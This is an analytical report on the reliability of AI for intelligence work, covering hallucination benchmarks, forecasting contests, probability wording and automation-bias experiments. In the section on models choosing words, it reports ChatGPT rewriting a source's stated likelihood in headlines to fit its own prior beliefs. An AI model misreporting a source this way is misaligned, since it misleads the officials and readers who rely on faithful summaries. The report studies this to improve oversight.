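In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on the market. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave it a "hallucination rate" of 59%, although it answers about two thirds of the test questions correctly. A minister who saw the 59% in a briefing would probably conclude that the model is wrong more often than it is right.

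The confusion comes from the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, defines the rate as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Correct answers do not appear in the formula at all. The rate shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. To find the share of all questions that it gets wrong, a reader also needs its accuracy, which is the share of all questions that it gets right:

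share of all questions wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Artificial Analysis did not state Astra's accuracy in that article, but ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the start of November, the most accurate model outside the Fable family had answered 66% of the questions correctly. If Astra did at least as well, it failed to give a correct answer to at most 34% of the questions, and gave a wrong answer to at most about 20% (59% of 34%).

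The same conversion works for two other models without guessing at their accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable got 22% wrong. Dividing that by the 32% it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a published net score of 54 and a published hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

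| Out of 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | at least 66 | at most 20 | at most 14 | 59% | at most 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

The last column is closest to the risk for someone reading a finished paper, who normally sees only the answers a model gave and not the questions it declined. Of the answers each model gave, about a quarter of Fable's and about one in fourteen of Carbon's were wrong.

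An analyst who can check every answer against the files might prefer Fable, because it knows more, but Carbon is much safer if nobody will check the answers before they reach a minister. A system with a low hallucination rate is not necessarily useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

Professional AI writers have also made the minister's mistake. A newsletter item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, described the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. By that definition, right and wrong answers would total 142% of the questions. The same newsletter had defined the rate correctly in *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The model actually got about 40% of all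 questions wrong, which is 88% of the 46% it didn't answer correctly. That agrees with the net score of 13 in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

That score of 13 was the best of 40 models in November 2025, and only four of them scored above zero. A year later Carbon scored 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, lowering most models' scores. An error rate from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to a product that a new model helped write.

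Progress isn't always steady, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The rate then rose to 59% in the next Astra. In between, the test had dropped questions that nearly every model answers correctly, but the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so this change should hardly affect it, and at least part of the rise is probably real.

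### Summaries, citations and long documents

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall. Analysts more often give a model documents and ask what is in them, which is easier in one respect because the documents contain the answer. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, has models summarize short news articles and counts how many summaries contain information that was not in the original. In August 2025, the rates for leading models ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%, according to TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information*.

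These rates are low, but they apply to each summary. At 1.4%, roughly the rate for the better models on that list, a briefing that drew on 50 independent summaries would have about an even chance of containing invented information. The test detects only additions, so a summary that left out the order for blood supplies at the field hospital would pass.

The results look far worse when an assistant has to find the material itself. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, cites European Broadcasting Union tests in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases, counting any answer with at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. An analyst who pastes in a diplomat's cable and asks for a summary is closer to the conditions of Vectara's test, while one who types an open question into a tool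 connected to a large archive is closer to those of the broadcasters' tests.

Newer tests penalise false citations heavily. In a legal test from the company Harvey, which Artificial Analysis runs on 120 private tasks, work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, such as an invented citation, even if three AI or human judges approve every item on the checklist. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra more than doubled Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate on this test. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how often Astra fails, because doubling could mean going from 4% to 8% or from 40% to 80%.

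Strict scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI, uses 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks. Each document has about 13 criteria. A model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would meet all of them about a third of the time. So a typical failure may be one missed footnote in an otherwise sound answer. Whether that matters depends on the footnote, and a minister cannot know which one the model missed.

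Another test, AA-AnalystAgent, consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed every attempt at the other questions, to 92.5%, if it failed only one attempt at each. An intelligence product normally contains the result of one attempt, and an analyst can easily check that result by running the question again before sending the product.

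A new version can also get worse at one task while improving overall. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper counterpart to Astra, scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software code, because it left out key facts more often. An agency that upgraded because of the general score would have bought a tool that omits key facts more often, at least on that kind of question. Agencies need to rerun their own tests whenever a supplier changes the model.

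### Forecasts

Ministers also want to know what will happen next, and researchers can test AI against people on equal terms at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets questions about future events and scores the answers once the events are over. Metaculus (2026) emphasises that a model cannot have learned the outcomes in training, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are submitted. The percentage of correct forecasts would mean little on its own, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* therefore argues for comparing forecasters on the same questions.

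*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to make forecasts. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question. That is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

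| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals | Significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A tie in a test like this does not prove the teams are equal. In the spring round, for example, the professionals answered only 99 of the 297 questions, according to Metaculus, and a sample that small can miss a small but real advantage. The result also depends on choosing good bots. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

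The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test called ForecastBench, reached a similar conclusion in July. Its article *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the people and the AI models were not forecasting at the same time. *The copier line*, a critique of the test, reports that 442 of the test's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A reader could have used the market price instead of the human or AI forecasts on those questions, but few intelligence questions have a market price.

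Sometimes the bots did better because people read too much into a pattern. The professionals put the chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl at 78%, and the bots put it at 20%. He did not attend. Metaculus said the professionals had relied too heavily on his attendance in the previous two years and his association with Donald Trump, while the bots gave more weight to the lack of any report that he planned to be there. One hand-picked question proves little, but inference from past behaviour also contributed to the intelligence failure over Iraq.

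These results give little support for trusting human forecasts over AI forecasts by default, at least on questions of this kind. The people who tied with the bots were professional forecasters with scored records. A minister rarely has such a record for an analyst, and should ask for one for both the analyst and the AI system. The results also do not justify always trusting an AI forecast over a human one, because the full field of bots lagged well behind the best ten. If the two forecasts disagree, the most useful next step is to find out what each relied on, since one may draw on information the other lacks.

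### Secrets, deception and questions without answers

All the language-model and forecasting tests described here use material that differs from what agencies read. A model that summarises news articles well may struggle with an intercepted call full of nicknames, half-sentences and code words. Agencies can run similar tests on their own files, but they need enough cases. If testers check 300 outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. With 30 error-free outputs, the limit is about 10%. Both limits hold only if the testers picked the cases at random and future work resembles them.

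Deception is harder to allow for. Forecasting questions, such as Metaculus's example about Tesla's quarterly deliveries, aren't written to deceive the forecasters, but a hostile army will try to defeat the detector, and will try hardest with the launchers that matter most. Testers can partly simulate this by having a team try to fool the system, but the result still depends on how well that team imitates the enemy.

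Some of the most important questions never get a clear answer. A forecast of Tesla's deliveries can be checked on a known date, but a foreign leader's intentions may stay secret for decades. A government may also respond to a warning by reinforcing a border, and the attack may then never come. The warning would count as an error even if it had prevented a war. Analysts can partly get round these problems by attaching checkable predictions to a judgement. An assessment that a government has decided to attack, whether from a model or an analyst, can include the probability that the government will call up reserves or move field hospitals by a given date. Over many such predictions, a decision-maker would at least learn whether to believe the source on judgements that no one can check.

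## Experiments on how readers interpret stated uncertainty

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and found that they had all approved the wording without noticing that they disagreed about it. As he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

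*NIE 29 1* (1951), the follow-up estimate, still repeated the phrase word for word. A decade later, military planners privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

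Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. He kept "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that the chart gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers were poets too, and would not notice a carefully chosen word. Today's official yardsticks also tie phrases to numbers, but the numbers are different. An 85% chance was "probable" on Kent's chart and is "very likely" under the current American rules.

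### How much readings vary

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other expressions. Later research is a little more encouraging. Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that most had similar average meanings in different groups of people. The main exception was "possible", which some people placed near zero and others near 50%.

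A minister's interpretation may differ from the average, though, because individuals vary far more than averages do. Even the averages do not always match the official ranges. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles human ratings from earlier studies, in which people put "almost certain" at 92% on average. American analysts who follow the rules use the phrase only for probabilities of 95% or more. On average, readers therefore allow for an 8% chance that the judgement is wrong, when the analyst meant 5% at most.

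How readers interpret a phrase expressing uncertainty also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, describes experiments in which people gave the same phrase a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. When events were equally common, people gave the phrase a higher probability if the consequences were severe. A surprise attack is both rare and severe, so its rarity would lower the probability readers assign while its severity would raise it. Official tables that assign probabilities to such phrases don't correct for either effect.

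### Printing the range beside the word

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways to show readers the American ranges, with 924 online participants. Some participants saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click to open the full table or hold the mouse over the phrase to see its range, and a control group got no guide. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. Readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time with brackets and 32% without any guide. Printing Kent's chart inside the back cover of every estimate, as some of his supporters wanted, would probably have helped very little.

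The scoring may have exaggerated both the misunderstanding and the benefit. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the same data, points out that the scoring penalised people for being more precise than the official range. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 10–15% lost marks even though that falls within the official 5–20%, while someone who copied the range out of the brackets got full marks.

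A larger experiment makes it unlikely that the benefit is only a product of the scoring. Mandel and Irwin (2023) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. Numbers, with or without words, did better than words alone on three measures of agreement. Including numbers also helped people tell low probabilities from high ones, and made them less likely to answer "50%" when they meant "I don't know". *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* reports that earlier research on the UN climate panel's reports, which use a similar scale of words, also found that readers did better when the range was in the text.

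Another approach is to change the table to fit how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built tables this way, and people understood them better than the official tables of the climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. A better table still leaves readers with different meanings in mind, so it works best with printed ranges.

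### Probability mistaken for confidence

Readers also have to distinguish a judgement's probability from its analytic confidence, which rates how well founded the judgement is. If a paper calls a border crossing "likely" but gives the judgement low confidence, readers commonly make the mistake of lowering the probability to about even.

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that both intelligence analysts and people with no such background confused confidence with probability. When participants turned a confidence rating into a range of numbers, the rating moved the whole range up or down more than it changed the range's width, when it should have changed the width more. The result for analysts is more troubling because they write these ratings for other people.

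AI makes this confusion more likely because software developers use "confidence" differently. The 0.87 that a classifier assigns to a suspected bomber is usually called a confidence score, but it is at best a probability. A commander used to intelligence papers could easily read "87% confidence" as "high confidence" and conclude that somebody had weighed the evidence and found it solid.

### The dispute over numbers

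Dhami and Mandel (2021) point out in *Words or numbers?* that nearly all the agencies that wrote rules on probability after the Iraq failure chose lists of words. Both researchers think numbers would be better on balance. Mandel also chaired SAS-114, a NATO research group on assessing and communicating uncertainty in intelligence. The experiments above support the central claim of those who favor numbers, which is that numbers reduce misunderstanding.

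The main objection to stating uncertainty in numbers is that they look more scientific than the judgements behind them. A 2007 American estimate on Iraq left them out because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) derived testable predictions from this objection in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, readers who see them should be more willing to support a risky action, or should at least give the analyst's view more weight, whether or not it favours the action. They should also be less willing to wait for more information.

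The researchers ran their experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Contrary to the objection, participants who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who read them in words. This may be because readers are less likely to overlook the 30% chance of failure when they see "70%" than when they see "likely to succeed."

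The same experiments also gave the critics some support. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence, especially among those who were poor at the task. So a number can be easier to understand than a word and still be a worse estimate. Percentages from language models can have the same problem, since the models are also overconfident on hard questions.

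Readers can also miss doubt that is expressed in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an experiment with about 2,300 members of the public. Readers gave a message about a present fact an average uncertainty rating of 4.54 when it expressed the uncertainty in words, 3.70 when it used numbers, and 3.72 when it mentioned no uncertainty. The effects were smaller for statements about the future. A minister might therefore read "about 12,000 troops, give or take 2,000" as "12,000 troops". The experiment by Friedman and colleagues is closer to a minister's situation, since its participants had to judge a proposed action, but a writer who wants readers to notice the doubt should probably state it in words as well as numbers.

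The claim that readers dislike numbers has less support. In Irwin and Mandel's research, most non-experts preferred them. The analysts were about evenly split, and most people in both groups found numbers more informative. People who write intelligence may resist numbers more than the people who read it do.

Words used to express a probability can also imply a recommendation. Someone who thinks a raid has a 30% chance of success could write that there is "some chance" it will work or that success is "doubtful". The first phrase implies that the raid should go ahead, and the second that it should not. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed such implied recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, while numbers did the opposite. This is a reason for an intelligence agency, which is meant to inform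 policy without making it, to use numbers.

Collins and Mandel also tested whether stating probabilities as numbers rather than words protects a forecaster's reputation. Numbers helped when the forecaster had given an event a low probability and it happened. When a low-probability event did not happen, forecasters who had used words seemed more credible. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. Numbers may therefore protect an agency from blame less than it hopes.

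Broniatowski (2019) argues in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* that decision-makers often lack the background to interpret an analysis and need its bottom-line meaning in context. A minister told there is a 30% chance of a coup may not know that the usual figure for that country is 2%. This is a good reason to explain the number, but not to leave it out. For most judgements, a verbal probability phrase with its numerical range in brackets is a sensible compromise. It keeps much of the benefit of numbers without making the analyst pretend to know that the chance is 63% rather than 66%.

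### From test subjects to ministers

None of these experiments used ministers. The closest participants were the 407 professionals in the 2017 experiments and the 1,894 national security officials in a later study. That study, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), found flaws in the officials' own judgements of uncertainty, so working in national security does not by itself make people good at handling probabilities. In the 2017 experiments, the results did not support the objections to numbers for either professionals or online participants, which suggests that ordinary samples are a fair guide to the direction of an effect.

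The experiments are better evidence that readers misread these phrases than of how much they misread them. Participants read a short invented passage alone and have nothing at stake. A minister may have read last month's paper on the same subject and can ask the briefer what "likely" means, as Kent's questioner did. The minister may also have already promised to act, and so have a reason to read "a fair chance" as good news. The cases of 1951 and 1961 show that very senior readers misread these phrases, but not how often. Results from analysts apply better to writing intelligence than to reading it, because analysts know the official scale and many ministers probably do not.

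### When a model chooses the words

Language models learned words such as "likely" from text by people who used them in many ways. When asked directly, most models define these words sensibly. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with people's averages from Mosteller and Youtz. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. They differed most on "possible", which people put at about 37 and models at about 51.

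Models also assigned higher probabilities than people to most of the other expressions. The gap seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", though the evidence for this was weak. If a model describes an attack as "unlikely", a human reader will therefore tend to infer a lower probability than the model assigns to the word.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether models were self-consistent by giving each one a number, asking for a matching phrase, and asking in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Errors this small can still cross a boundary on the yardstick, for example by turning a 78% judgement ("likely" in American usage) into an 83% one ("very likely"). Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every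 time.

A model that defines a word correctly may still use it incorrectly. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer science questions while stating its uncertainty in words. They then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right.

| Phrase | Average human reading | Official US range | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 95–99% | 68% |
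| Very likely | 85% | 80–95% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 55–80% | 0% |

The scores in the last column are not the rates at which GPT-4o was right, because an answer could contain several such phrases and the method averaged their scores. A phrase that appears in few answers also gets an unreliable score. The 0% for "likely" therefore does not mean that every answer containing the word was wrong. But the scores suggest that a reader who took the model's words at their ordinary meaning would have trusted the wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the ordinary meanings were worse than chance at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones.

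An agency might try to solve this by working out what "likely" means in a particular model's output and translating it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether such a translation would hold, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged the results for each uncertainty phrase.

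With GPT-5, a phrase's average value on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence with an error of 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on different kinds of questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were smaller, at 8 and 12 points. Numbers assigned to phrases using shipping reports might therefore be badly wrong for reports on tribal politics. The method also measures only whether a model repeats its answer, which it can do even when the answer is wrong.

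None of these experiments compared models' use of probability words with an official yardstick. But they give readers no reason to assume that "likely" means 55–75% in a British paper, or 55–80% in an American one, if a model chose the word and nobody checked it.

The problem also affects judgements originally made by people, because models summarise and rewrite them. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked 94 people and 10 models how sure a speaker was when describing something as "probable", "unlikely" and so on. Seven of the models answered much as people did when the speaker's claim could not be verified. When the models had prior beliefs about the claim, those beliefs influenced their answers much more than people's own beliefs influenced theirs.

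In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two almost identical passages. One passage said scientists thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, and the headline said they "conclude" that it was. The other said scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination increased the risk of autism, and the headline mentioned only a "possible link". ChatGPT was right about the science in both cases, but it misreported the passages. If an agent in a foreign ministry reports that a supposedly loyal general will "probably" defect, a model that assigns this a low probability may weaken the warning before any minister sees it. Surprising reports are the most likely to be altered in this way, and they are often the most important.

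Repeated rewriting can also remove doubt altogether. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after about a hundred successive rewrites by AI models. Readers rated the rewritten versions half a point to one point more credible on a seven-point scale, even when the original had been full of careful qualifications. The rewriting had less effect on what readers said they would do. An intelligence report will go through far fewer rewrites, so the effect on it is probably smaller.

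Agencies can avoid much of this by not letting the model choose the phrase. The model can give a number, and ordinary software can look up the matching phrase in the yardstick and print both. When an analyst has already made the judgement, the software can copy the analyst's phrase and its range into the summary unchanged. Readers would then at least know what probability the product states. Whether a model's number deserves any trust still depends on how accurate its earlier numbers were.

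## Experiments on reliance on AI advice and how understanding is measured

A minister who knows what "likely" means still has to decide whether to believe the judgement. If an AI system made it, the minister should aim for what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting the judgement when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail at this through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer their own judgement even when the machine's is more reliable.

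### Three ways to measure understanding

The simplest way to find out whether people understand AI is to ask them. On one common questionnaire, the Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy (SNAIL), people rate themselves on 31 items covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Their ratings show how much they think they know. A knowledge test instead asks factual questions about AI, so people can't get a high score just by being confident. But someone may know how developers train a model and still fail to notice when its output is wrong.

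To measure how well people can tell right AI outputs from wrong ones, researchers have to give them a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and record which ones they accept. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, and 80 are right. A reader scores a point for each right judgement accepted and each wrong one rejected.

| Reader | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Score | d′ | c |
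|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0 | lowest possible |
| Accepts half at random | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Discerning | 72 | 5 | 87 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Discerning but wary | 48 | 1 | 67 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The discerning reader accepts 77 judgements in all. Someone who accepted 77 at random would score only about 66, but would appear equally trusting in a survey of how much people trust AI.

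The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a reader can tell right judgements from wrong ones from how willing the reader is to accept judgements in general. Both are calculated from the hit rate (the share of right judgements the reader accepts) and the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong judgements the reader accepts). The discerning reader has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 25%.

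d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 25% becomes −0.67. The measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is zero for anyone who treats right and wrong judgements alike. The criterion, c, measures willingness to trust and is lower for more trusting readers. Automation bias appears as a high false-alarm rate, and algorithm aversion as a low hit rate.

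The wary reader discriminates almost as well as the discerning one but scores 20 points lower, and would have done better by accepting everything. Teaching people to distrust AI can therefore make their decisions worse if it changes only c.

In many experiments, readers rate their confidence in an output instead of answering yes or no. Researchers then often score the ratings with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen right output than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

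### The automation bias curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it in a military task. Their 9,016 participants came from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each had to decide from a few identifying features whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy.

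After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten real rounds. In each, they had ten or seven seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden. After answering, most received a suggested identification from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

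The researchers combined three measures into an index of AI background: familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI), experience (such as programming or using AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions). They estimated how often people at each level of the index would switch after receiving AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
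|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

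The downward part of the curve is weaker than it looks. The published coefficients imply that 16% is the prediction for a combined index score of 1.0, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the prediction is about 19%, close to the 20% for people with no AI background. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the estimates for experts depend on relatively few people. The knowledge test was also too hard to distinguish between most participants, since only 25 of the 9,016 got both questions right.

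A larger problem is that switching can be reasonable. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, so many of those who switched were replacing a guess with the advice of a system they may have just been told was extensively tested. Horowitz and Kahn's main measure counts a switch the same way whether the advice was right or wrong.

An additional analysis in the same study comes closer to measuring discrimination. Among people who had done badly in practice, the researchers compared switches from a wrong answer to a right one with switches from right to wrong. About half of the switches were improvements among people with the least AI background, as expected by chance, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people use its advice more strongly than the curve does.

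### Army cadets on the same task

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, to make sure participants could check the advice against the picture.

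When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. Average scores on a scale of trust in AI would not have predicted this gap, because they were almost the same for the two groups (0.61 and 0.59).

The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is sensible in principle, but the "extensively tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other one. A supplier could easily mislead an officer with the same habit by making an unsupported claim about testing.

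The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected right advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, but these figures are doubtful. According to the paper, they cover rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and there were 516 such rounds for the cadets. However, the cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. Advice that was right or wrong at random should have contradicted them in only about half of those. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's right answer and the participant kept it. The public's numbers have the same problem. The result on wrong advice is more reliable, because switching to a wrong answer is an error however one counts the rounds.

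The cadets' advantage may not come from their education in AI. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who are good at a task need less advice. They also took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI errors familiar. In the statistical model, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, the model could only detect a straight-line relationship, so this result can't confirm or contradict the curve from the earlier experiment.

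Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias. He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets are also decades younger than most of the generals and ministers who read strategic intelligence.

### What readers think a model knows

A reader of a written product usually has no picture to check. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested a closer situation. They showed 301 Americans questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from school physics to professional knowledge, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers and was not allowed to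 look anything up.

The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which participants could not see. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing, so the explanations did not convey what the probabilities showed about which answers to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

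In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. A minimal version of about nine words gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the minimal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A minister may therefore find a ten-page AI-written assessment more convincing than a one-page version just because it is longer.

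People were less confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the two happened to agree. In those cases, readers' judgements of the answers were noticeably better in both calibration and discrimination.

However, their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants were free to disagree with the model but chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them did not know enough about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. This lack of knowledge matters less for a minister, who can respond to a doubtful report by delaying a decision or asking for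 more intelligence.

The models in these experiments are several generations old. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers would probably overestimate a more accurate model by less, because there is less room to overestimate it, but they might not be any better at spotting its remaining errors.

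### Self-rated knowledge and self-assessment

Participants in the same experiments also estimated how well they would do on each subject without help. On the questions answered by GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half right had an AUC of 0.600, and the rest had 0.579. In both groups, their stated confidence differed from the model's accuracy by an average of about 29 percentage points. Participants who thought they were knowledgeable about a subject were little or no better at judging the model's answers on it.

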